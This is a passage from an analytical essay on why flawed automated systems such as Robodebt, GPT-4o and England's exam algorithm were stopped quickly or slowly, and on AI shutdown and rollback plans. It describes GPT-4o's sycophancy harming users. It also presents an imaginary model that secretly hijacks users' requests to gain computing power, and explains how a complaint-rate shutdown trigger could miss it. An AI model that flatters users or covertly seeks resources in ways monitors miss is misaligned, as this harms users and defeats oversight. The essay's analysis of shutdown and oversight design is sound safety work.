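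These targets gave OpenAI a reason to preserve the trait, but they do not show that anybody kept the model sycophantic in order to meet them. The company withdrew HH within days and replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering default, although both decisions risked lower usage. Unlike Meta, OpenAI is not known to have limited how much revenue its safety staff could sacrifice. The better-supported criticism is that it trusted its usage figures too much, since HH won its trial partly because people came back more often.

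Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish which came first, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it suggests that a company should not take frequent use as proof that its product is helping.

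### Retired in February 2026

During a public question session in late October 2025, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would remove the model on 13 February. The company said newer models now had warmer personalities and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

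The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand for GPT-4o, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of users had been paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those with access. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could have meant several hundred thousand people.

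OpenAI's announcement did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that, in internal meetings, officials said the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and wanted to move people to safer models. The two reasons are compatible, since low usage made the model easier to retire and the risk made retiring it more urgent.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, but this time OpenAI did not reverse it. Some opponents objected that many users had romantic relationships with the model and that OpenAI was withdrawing it the day before Valentine's Day. Others compared the concern about mental health to old panics over violent video games.

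The April rollback took four days, but 190 days passed between the first removal of GPT-4o and the final one. Technical readiness doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5 was available in August and OpenAI switched everyone to it at once. The rollback returned people to a chatbot they had been using the week before, whereas the August removal took away one that had been the default for well over a year and around which people had built working habits and relationships.

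Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported shortly before the deadline in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Software developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other programs use its models. But on 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. In August 2026, the newest frozen version still available dated from November 2024, before the updates that had caused the trouble. A user who moves to a home-made substitute may keep something close to the old personality but lose ChatGPT's newer safeguards, such as the switch to another model in a sensitive conversation.

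Retiring one model could not end emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI sampled conversations after GPT-5's release and found possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. That was a larger share than were still choosing GPT-4o in January.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. That November, six adults and a teenager, or their families, filed seven more suits. Fortune (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. In February 2026, a California court brought together about a dozen cases over suicides, delusions and other harm.

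Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, said OpenAI should have acted sooner. Plaintiffs' lawyers credit their suits with pushing the company to retire the model. The suits may have influenced the January 2026 decision, but they are less likely to explain the first removal, which came before most of them were filed.

OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise and respond to distress. It has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In court it describes ChatGPT as a service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. A federal court in Florida has treated a rival company's chatbot as a product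 because the claims concerned particular design features.

The plaintiffs will also have to show that the model caused the harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably account for many of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. Individual conversations are stronger evidence, as are internal warnings if the plaintiffs can prove they were given.

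Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued since it retired GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and dependency. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three suits it filed the same week to join the California proceedings over GPT-4o.

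### How much notice to give

Developers retire models regularly, and the notice they give varies.

| Models | Access ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Three of Anthropic's Claude 3 models | Mid-2025 | Two months |
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final removal from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |

Anthropic gave two months' notice before retiring Claude 3, but people were still distressed. About 200 attended a mock funeral for the model in San Francisco, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The columnist argues that people deserve at least several months to try other models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. He discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, but his argument does not depend on which company is better. Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

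Business customers now get more help from OpenAI than individuals do. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets companies and universities turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. Research cited by Wu recommends a similar process for APIs, in which developers first mark a function as outdated, point to a replacement and only later remove it. But the recommended replacement may not last long. OpenAI had presented GPT-5.1 as one of the models shaped by feedback from GPT-4o's users, then retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

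A long notice period before retiring a harmful model leaves vulnerable people using it for longer. OpenAI reduced that risk between August and February by limiting GPT-4o to paying users and diverting sensitive conversations, while it worked on warmer successors. It could have used those six months to prepare users for the retirement. But in October Altman was still promising that the model would stay for now, so its most attached users had little reason to look for an alternative until they had 15 days left.

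## Why some systems were stopped in days and others in years

In August 2020, the British government withdrew an algorithm for grading exams in England four days after students received its first results. Arkansas took about three years to stop using an algorithm that cut disabled people's hours of home care. Nobody made money from the exam algorithm, so its quick withdrawal fits the idea that profit keeps flawed systems running. But it also differed from the slower cases in other ways that could explain why it was withdrawn sooner.

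### England's exam algorithm

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades, especially for A-levels, which decide university places. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to arrange calculated grades with a similar distribution to other years.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the grading method. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject. The algorithm predicted each school's spread of grades from its past results, adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades to students in the teachers' rank order.

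Suppose teachers expect six of their 20 biology students to get an A, but the algorithm predicts four. The top four get As, and the fifth and sixth get Bs no matter how well they might have done. When a school had very few students in a subject, the algorithm relied more on the teachers' grades, because there were too few past results to predict from.

The teachers' grades were optimistic, so Ofqual did not simply use them. They would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. But any calculated grade has a problem, which Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, described in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 will miss it in a normal year. Calculating grades means choosing those 200 in advance, and each can reasonably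 say she would probably have got the A.

The algorithm gave 39.1% of A-level entries a lower grade than teachers had and 2.2% a higher one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About 177,000 students, nearly two thirds of the total, had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

Some students did gain, as the share of entries graded A or above at independent schools, which charge fees and often have small classes, rose from 43.3% in 2019 to 48.7%. At state sixth-form colleges it barely moved, from 21.9% to 22.0%. Nobody had designed the algorithm to favour independent schools, and nobody earned anything from the difference. The government's own interest was to keep grades comparable from year to year.

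Results came out on Thursday 13 August. On Saturday afternoon Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams. Williamson phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at about ten that night. By Sunday night it had decided that only the teachers' grades would work. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) announced on Monday that each student would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

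Schools had submitted the teachers' grades in June, so the fallback was ready and the government did not have to hire staff, buy software or refund money. It could also correct past decisions at once by reissuing the A-level results. Universities bore much of the burden, because they had to find places for students who now met their offers. The switch to teachers' grades also widened the existing gap between independent schools, where the share of entries at A or above rose to 60.4%, and sixth-form colleges, where it rose to 31.5%.

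Four days also understates the delay. In March, Ofqual had advised ministers to hold socially distanced exams, and had ranked calculated grades below both that option and postponing the exams. Counting from that advice, the government took about five months to change course. Before results day, HEPI's *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* warned that the algorithm might lower as many as 30% of teachers' grades. Ofqual also knew that the algorithm would underrate some strong students at weak schools, and was relying on appeals to help them.

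In August 2020, students across England saw their grades on the same morning, with university places at stake within days. Robodebt letters went out over several years, and few recipients knew anyone else who had one. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also used algorithms that summer and then reissued grades based on teachers' judgements. Any one minister's personality is therefore unlikely to explain why the algorithms' grades were withdrawn so quickly.

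### Arkansas's care-hours algorithm

Arkansas had no ready fallback. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2026), its officials also admitted that they did not know how the algorithm worked. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed errors the plaintiffs found and often lacked the expertise to find them. The article says a federal court ordered the agency to stop, but Johnson and colleagues say a state court did.

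After the ruling, officials scrambled to set up a new process and train people to assess care needs. The state paid $460,000 to settle with three plaintiffs, an average of about $153,000. Hundreds of others whose care it had cut received nothing. Paying 300 of them the same average would have cost another $46 million. The system's developer, interRAI, did not have to contribute.

The state paid for fewer hours of care while it used the algorithm, so it had a financial reason to continue. But officials may also take three years to stop using an algorithm that saves them nothing if they cannot detect its errors and have no other way to allocate care.

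A lawsuit is slow and expensive for the people who bring it. In a similar case in Idaho, the legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time. At $300 an hour, that time alone would cost $600,000, far more than one person on Medicaid could pay. The settlement restored the original care budgets of the people affected.

### Two surveys of abandoned systems

Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 disputed systems from research articles, incident databases and expert suggestions. They wanted systems with a range of uses and enough public documents to build a timeline for each, then looked for patterns in the timelines. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States.

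The study describes six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In discovery, people learn that a system exists or does harm. They investigate it in diagnosis and publicise their concerns in dissemination. Dialogue is the argument with the owner, and decision is the owner's choice to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone. Death covers what happens after abandonment, including any compensation. Most owners in the study did not revisit a system's past decisions after abandoning it, so England's reissued grades were unusual.

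Seven factors affected whether and how quickly a system ended:

- **Users or subjects:** Consumer products ended sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them.
- **Purpose:** Critics could campaign more effectively when an owner had said openly what the system was for, such as cutting spending.
- **Dependencies:** A chatbot is easier to remove than a system on which other work depends.
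- **Public notice:** Some owners who announced their plans early dropped them before anyone came to harm.
- **Access:** Independent audits were very effective, but outsiders often could not test the system or obtain realistic data.
- **Visibility:** Press coverage and widely shared posts often prompted a response.
- **Regulation:** A specific ban worked faster than a lawsuit under older laws. Every case that a court or regulator decided took much longer than the voluntary ones.

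Visibility can greatly affect how long a system lasts. Oregon's child welfare department had been piloting a risk prediction tool for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story. Two weeks later, the department decided to drop the tool. In Pittsburgh, the police used a crime prediction system for 20 months before the public learned of it from a research paper. Neither system is known to have made money, so obscurity alone can keep a system running.

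For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues studied only government systems that had been paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked experts and searched news and official documents, and found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They studied 12 in depth, including Robodebt and MiDAS, and interviewed 23 people. Agencies had cancelled 31 of the 61 after putting them into use. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

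| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
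| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The reasons add up to 147, or about 2.4 for each system, so the table cannot show which reason was decisive. "Legal action" also covers nine bans passed by city councils, which leaves ten court challenges. The survey has no surviving systems for comparison, so it cannot show that press coverage makes cancellation more likely. Journalists may have criticised just as many systems that are still running.

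Neither survey measures profit, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that public documents may not reveal financial motives. Redden and colleagues have no category for money, but their most common reason, ineffectiveness, may include it. They count a system as effective if it does what its designers intended. An agency that wants savings could therefore drop an accurate system because it saves too little and keep an inaccurate one that appears to save a lot.

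*How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* (Gules-Guctas, 2025) examined 71 American court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits. It found that the systems departed from the law because of flawed data, poor design choices or the inherent limits of the software. These causes explain how a flaw gets into a system, but not why an agency leaves it there after finding out. The dockets also exclude people who never sued. An earlier dissertation by Gules-Guctas, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), found that redress depended on claimants' persistence and on whether they could bring a due process claim. A system that harms people who are too ill or too poor to persist may therefore last longer, regardless of how much money it makes.

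### The six cases compared

| Case | Who gained | How much | Who could stop it | Time from warning to stop | What forced the change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australian government | A$751 million recovered unlawfully | Ministers, department heads, courts | 5 years | Test case and Solicitor-General's advice | Compensation claims, with payments into 2028 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Benefits service and the ministries that funded benefits | €33 million a year in booked savings | Ministers and the Council of State | At least 2 years | New court ruling, after press investigations | Payment system and a compensation bill near €12 billion |
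| MiDAS | State penalty account, later job training | Unknown; first refunds were $20.8 million | The agency and courts | 4 months | Probably a lawsuit | Software until 2026, and disputes over old findings |
| Medicare Advantage | Insurers and their members | $76 billion in 2026 | CMS and Congress | Not stopped; corrections began in 2010 | CMS's revised risk model | Payments 14% above traditional Medicare |
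| Meta's scam ads | Meta, scammers and sales agencies | $7 billion a year from the riskiest ads | Meta's executives | Not stopped; staff made that estimate in 2024 | Threat of fines, in a few markets | The advertising system and much of the income |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI and attached users | Unknown | OpenAI's managers | Days for the April update, 10 months for the model | Mockery, then safety concerns and low use | An older version for developers |

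The times are not strictly comparable, because each starts at the first known warning, which depends on how much an inquiry uncovered. Robodebt's five years start with confidential legal advice that the Royal Commission made public. The delay was about three years if counted from the newspaper complaints of late 2016. The four months for MiDAS start with a lawsuit, but Michigan officials may have received earlier, unpublished warnings. The Dutch figure runs from Sandra Palmen's internal memo of 2017 to 2019, when the court changed its position, but the first ruinous debts were about ten years old by then.

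The amounts also differ in kind. Robodebt's A$751 million is money the government had to repay, whereas most of the Medicare excess is lawful income. Ranking the six cases by money and delay would therefore mean little. It is more useful to ask how each kind of gain affected the decision to stop a system.

### How different gains cause delay

Once a budget relies on a system's savings, stopping the system becomes more expensive, as it did in Australia. The Dutch ministries' €33 million transfer continued after officials had stopped measuring what the checks brought in, which shows that a budget commitment can outlast its justification. England did not have this problem because no budget depended on lower grades.

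Earmarked revenue mattered later. Michigan turned off its automatic fraud findings before it began spending the penalties on job training, but by the time it owed refunds, legislators were competing to spend the money in the same account.

An operator that would owe large refunds for an error may be willing to stop making it but not to admit it. In Medicare Advantage, the insurers would owe the refunds, so the government wants to re-examine past payments, and Humana went to court to prevent that. The lawsuits against OpenAI may similarly explain why the company did not mention harm when it announced that it was retiring GPT-4o.

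Lobbying matters when the beneficiary is outside the organisation that runs the system. The Australian government both ran Robodebt and benefited from it, so nobody had to lobby to keep it going. Medicare's insurers had to persuade CMS, and they won delays and concessions but could not save the old formula.

Users who are attached to a system can oppose its shutdown for reasons that outsiders respect. GPT-4o's users got it back within five days, and insurers can point to older people who might lose dental cover. England's students were just as vocal, but they wanted their system withdrawn. Johnson and colleagues' finding that consumer products end sooner may therefore hold only when consumers dislike the flaw.

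### Testing the profit explanation

Meta provides the best evidence that profit matters, because it treated similar advertisers differently where its incentives differed. It verified all its advertisers in Taiwan, where it expected fines to exceed its profits, but not in most other countries. Taiwan's rules required verification, so respect for the law may explain some of the difference. But staff had compared the fines with the profits, which suggests that money influenced the decision.

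Johnson and colleagues' survey includes a counterexample, a chatbot called Tessa. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was replacing its helpline staff with Tessa after they had voted to unionise. An activist then posted screenshots in which the chatbot gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder. One of the charity's executives accused her of lying, but two days after her post the charity announced it would shut Tessa down. Public embarrassment led it to do so even though it had already dismissed the people who could have taken over and presumably stood to save their wages.

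Profit also explains Robodebt less well after 2017, when officials knew the savings would fall far short. People who profit from a system have a reason to resist stopping it, but how long it lasts also depends on who finds out about its flaws and what they can do about them.

### Rival explanations

Laws and ministerial orders can leave an operator with little choice. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had to carry out the minister's policy unless it directly contradicted the regulator's legal duties. Legal constraint best explains the Dutch case, where the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and the rule determined how much parents lost. In Medicare Advantage, it explains why CMS cannot lower the benchmarks by itself, but not why CMS has never cut risk scores by more than the legal minimum. It does not explain Robodebt, which broke the law. Mandated systems can also be stopped quickly.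 In England, the minister who had ordered calculated grades agreed to abandon them within a weekend.

Ignorance best explains the cases of Arkansas, where officials admitted it in court, and the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy. If ignorance were the usual cause, operators would stop soon after learning of a flaw, as OpenAI did in April. But Australian officials had legal advice against averaging before Robodebt began, and Meta's own staff measured its income from scams. Ofqual was only partly ignorant, since it knew about the flaw but underestimated the public reaction. Profit may also contribute to ignorance, because an operator that gains from an error has less reason to look for it.

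Ideology may explain why governments aim these systems at welfare claimants. Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences* that historical biases against the poor shape systems for detecting benefit fraud. This argument fits Robodebt's presumption of debt, the Dutch reaction to a television report on Bulgarian fraud, and the Michigan consultants who thought staff were too reluctant to find people guilty, but it does not explain Medicare Advantage or Meta.

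Ideology also does little to explain when a system stops. The coalition that introduced Robodebt was still in power when it ended income averaging in November 2019, and there is little sign that its views on welfare had changed. Budget pressure had not gone away either. Ideology and budget pressure help explain why the government resisted for so long, but the court case better explains why it gave in when it did.

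Officials' fear of blame probably helped keep Robodebt going after 2017, but it can also speed up a decision, because a minister who can blame a regulator has less to lose by reversing a policy. Taylor said that by that Sunday in August 2020, Williamson had accepted that anything other than teachers' grades would be "indefensible". In its announcement the next day, the government said that Ofqual had not anticipated the anomalies. Two weeks later, Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had known about such problems and had raised the model's risks with the department throughout.

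Fear of blame could explain both quick and slow decisions, so attributing a decision to it requires direct evidence of what officials feared. In the Robodebt case, officials' efforts to mislead the Ombudsman provide some evidence of this. In the Dutch dispute over unemployment benefit fines, the documents point at least partly to money, since the ministry listed a budget shortfall among its reasons for not reviewing all the fines.

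Old software best explains how long MiDAS survived as a platform, but not how long the harmful decisions lasted, because Michigan turned off automatic findings 11 years before it replaced the software. The Dutch service likewise dropped its risk model in 2019 but was still using the same payment system in 2024. A lack of trained staff can be a greater obstacle than old software, as it was in Arkansas, and so can a contract. Redden and colleagues describe how Indiana was tied to a contract for an automated benefits system that did not work as promised. The state and the company ended up in a long court fight.

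These explanations often apply together. Removing any one of the reasons Robodebt lasted five years might have ended it sooner, so it is misleading to assign each a fixed share of that time.

### The trouble with famous cases

In all six main cases, someone gained from a flaw, so these cases cannot show whether systems last longer when people profit from their flaws. The exam algorithm provides a comparison because nobody profited from its flaws, but it also had a ready fallback, a national audience and an urgent deadline. Any of these four conditions might explain why it was stopped quickly.

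Selective reporting can also make profit seem to keep flawed systems running when it does not. Suppose 100 flawed systems make money and 100 do not, and 20 of each last more than three years, so profit makes no difference to survival. If journalists uncover 15 of the long-lived profitable systems, because money makes a better story, and only five of the long-lived unprofitable ones, three quarters of the known long-lived cases will involve profit.

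The bias could also run the other way. A company that profits from a flaw has more reason to hide it, and a government may settle complaints one by one before anyone notices how many there are. Meta's projections, for example, became public only because Reuters obtained internal documents. Systems that still make money from undiscovered errors appear in neither survey.

A better test would follow a large group of systems from launch, whether or not anyone complained about them, and record how much each one saved or collected. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of government systems, which could supply the list of systems to follow. Researchers would also need budget figures and internal warnings, which operators have the most reason to keep private.

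## What AI shutdown and rollback plans provide for

Australian officials were able to pause Robodebt's online system in 2017, and OpenAI was able to roll back a GPT-4o update within days in 2025. But the officials wanted to keep using income averaging, while OpenAI wanted to remove the update. A plan for stopping an AI system therefore has to work even when the operator wants to keep it running.

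Four questions help in judging a shutdown or rollback plan: who may stop the system, what triggers the stop, what takes over the work, and who bears the lost income. The rules and commitments that governments and AI companies had adopted or proposed by late 2026 deal mainly with the first two questions, less with what takes over the work, and very little with lost income.

### The European Union's AI Act

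The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Under Article 26, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, the provider, which develops or sells the system, must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act.

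The overseer, the deployer and the provider may each have a reason to hesitate before shutting a system down. The overseer usually works for the deployer, the deployer may be saving money with the system, and the provider makes money from it. National authorities can also order a withdrawal, but they first have to learn about the problem, often from the same organisations.

The phrase "reason to consider" is useful because it means a provider cannot wait for certainty before acting. Australian officials left damaging legal advice on Robodebt in draft for more than a year. Under a similar test, the draft might have been enough to oblige them to act.

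What counts as a safe state depends on the system. Halting a program that raises debts stops its letters and delays the treasury's collections, while halting a program that pays benefits may leave claimants unable to pay their rent. None of these three duties requires anyone to keep staff ready to take over or specifies who pays for the interruption.

The duties also do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to a note beside Article 20 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Until then, operators can build the savings from a flawed system into their budgets. By Tullock's reasoning, that will make the system harder to stop once the duties apply.

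### The American budget office's deadline

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave American federal agencies one year, until 3 April 2026, to bring "high-impact" AI up to a minimum standard. His memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), counts AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had to document that they tested such AI before launch, monitored it afterwards and offered people a human review, among other practices. If a use falls short, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

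This trigger has an advantage over the European ones because a missing test or impact assessment is enough, and nobody has to prove harm. The duty covers only the AI function, so an agency can turn that off and leave the rest of its software running, as Michigan did with MiDAS's automatic fraud findings.

But the exceptions are wide. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would make people less safe overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has already spent its expected savings could easily describe a shutdown as such an impediment. The officer must put each waiver in writing, recertify it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

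The same officer is supposed to champion the agency's use of AI. OMB, which receives the reports, also prepares the president's budget, where the savings appear. An impact assessment must summarise a system's costs and expected savings. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but that reviewer also works for the agency. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system cannot sue to enforce it.

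The published waivers also don't show how many uses agencies ended by the deadline. A list of discontinued systems, with the reason for ending each one, would be much better evidence of whether the rule works.

A scheme like Robodebt might fall outside both sets of rules. Vought excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and income averaging is such a rule. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, which probably excludes a fixed formula. The Dutch risk model, which staff retrained on the results of their checks, would fit either definition more easily.

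In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and to have procedures for decommissioning them safely. Intended use is a weak test for a profitable flaw, because if an agency intends a program to raise as many debts as possible, the program can pass even when many of the debts are false. The framework also leaves each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance for risk where no guidelines exist.

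### Correcting a model already in use

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a much more detailed plan for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It recommends that developers prepare a range of restrictions, such as blocking certain users, limiting the number of prompts, removing a feature or forbidding high-stakes uses. If these are not enough, developers can take the model off the market, cut the power or destroy the model. They can also combine measures, for example by keeping emergency services connected while cutting off everyone else.

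A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), keeps the same range and adds that developers need thresholds for using it, along with continuous logging and monitoring.

Partial restrictions cost the developer less income than a shutdown, so it may be willing to use them sooner. Two early shutdowns also cost their developers little. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either model by then. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers build more on them. The case of GPT-4o supports this concern, although users' attachment to the model mattered at least as much as any software they had built on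 it.

A developer can withdraw only the copies of a model that it controls. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), or someone has stolen them, other people can keep running copies.

### Setting off the alarm

Some failures happen too quickly for people to meet and decide on a response. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest automatic triggers for rapid, well-understood failures and human judgement for the rest.

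They illustrate this with an imaginary model that secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. At first, about 15% of its replies are unrelated to the question, and an hour later about 30% are. People see only a tenth of the bad replies because the rest go straight into software. If users mark more than 3% of replies as unsatisfactory, the developer cuts off all but essential customers.

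The limit is only as good as the way the developer counts. Suppose it counts complaints as a share of all replies, and everyone who sees a bad reply complains. When 15% of replies are bad, the complaint rate is:

0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%

The complaint rate reaches the 3% limit only when 30% of replies are bad. If only one reader in five complains, the rate cannot exceed 2% even when every reply is bad, so it can never set off the trigger. If the developer instead counts complaints as a share of the replies people read, and one reader in five complains, the rate reaches the limit when 15% of replies are bad (0.15 × 0.20 = 3%). Appeal statistics understate a welfare system's errors in much the same way.

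A sensitive trigger causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose a serious incident happens on one day in 1,000, and the alarm always detects it but also sounds on 1% of ordinary days. In 1,000 days there will be about ten false alarms and one real one. Pausing the system for a day after every alarm is worthwhile only if an unchecked incident does more than 11 times as much harm as a day's outage. An incident involving a pathogen design tool surely does that much harm, but one involving a film recommendation system probably doesn't.

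Staff who have investigated ten false alarms may also respond more slowly to the eleventh. O'Brien and colleagues propose a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. This is sensible, but it does not settle whose losses should count in setting the thresholds. An operator loses income in every outage, while other people may suffer most of the harm from an incident, so an operator left to itself will tend to set the shutdown threshold too high.

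In the imaginary case, the trouble begins at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts the model down without further permission because the plan allows it. Toyota similarly lets any production worker pull a cord to stop the line. Such authority protects against delay, but employees also need to know that they will keep their jobs if they stop a profitable system by mistake.

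### A fallback that people have practised

The most sympathetic reason for keeping a system on is that people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that in some industries a sudden shutdown could kill people. For safety-critical work, they want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and to write them into contracts. An older model is usually the quickest to restore but may have the same fault. In an imaginary case they describe, the developer refuses to restore any earlier version before testing it for the behaviour that caused the shutdown.

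Human operators cost more than an automated system. The invented agency described earlier sends 1,000 demands a month. If a person needs two hours to decide each case and has 125 hours a month for casework, the agency would need 16 people to do all the work by hand. At $6,000 a month each, they would cost $96,000, or 40% of the $240,000 the agency wrongly keeps.

An agency may not need all 16 trained people. Four could handle 250 cases a month, which might be enough for an agency that collects debts, because most of the letters can wait. An agency that pays benefits could not leave three quarters of its claimants without money, so it would have to keep more staff or continue everyone's last correct payment while it caught up.

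Staff must also be able to do the work without the software. They need readable case files, current addresses, the legal rules in plain language and a list of the people a delay would hurt most. A developer needs to know which companies use its model, where copies are running and whom to call first. Arkansas had to set up a process and train assessors after a court had ruled against the algorithm it used to set care hours.

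Rehearsals test whether these plans work, and they can also uncover errors in the software's decisions. Suppose that once a month the invented agency's four reserve staff take one day's cases, about 48, and decide them by hand without seeing the software's results. This takes them about four days. Because 30% of the demands are false, they should find about 14 false ones. A manager relying on the agency's appeal statistics, which suggest an error rate of 6%, would expect three. A single rehearsal would therefore show that the appeal statistics greatly understate the error rate.

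An operator that profits from the errors has a reason to skip the rehearsal, which is a good argument for letting an outside body set the date, choose the cases and see the results.

The harm that a shutdown would do to dependent users is therefore more a reason to prepare a fallback before launch than a reason never to shut the system down. O'Brien and colleagues note that where no adequate fallback is possible, it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

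### What an independent stopping authority needs

Drug trials offer a model for separating the power to stop from the power to restart. If a participant falls ill, either the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators can accept its advice or ask for more information. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials of Covid-19 vaccines or drugs in this way. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

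Under such a rule, Human Services would have needed outside approval to resume Robodebt after the 2017 pause. But approval is a weak safeguard if the authority sees only what the operator chooses to show it, as happened with the Ombudsman that year.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed rules for frontier developers that deal with part of this problem. Its framework of June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government stop companies from releasing models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe, or discourage them from doing so. It also asks governments and industry to make sure that independent evaluators have funding and access to the models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives further details:

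- Developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months.
- They would face civil penalties for false statements, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
- Each would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it.
- A rating and assignment system would keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

Penalties for false statements might have deterred the official who misled the Ombudsman. How evaluators are assigned also matters, because an evaluator with no other ties to a developer still depends on that developer's fee if the developer can replace it next year.

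In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026). He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced systems.

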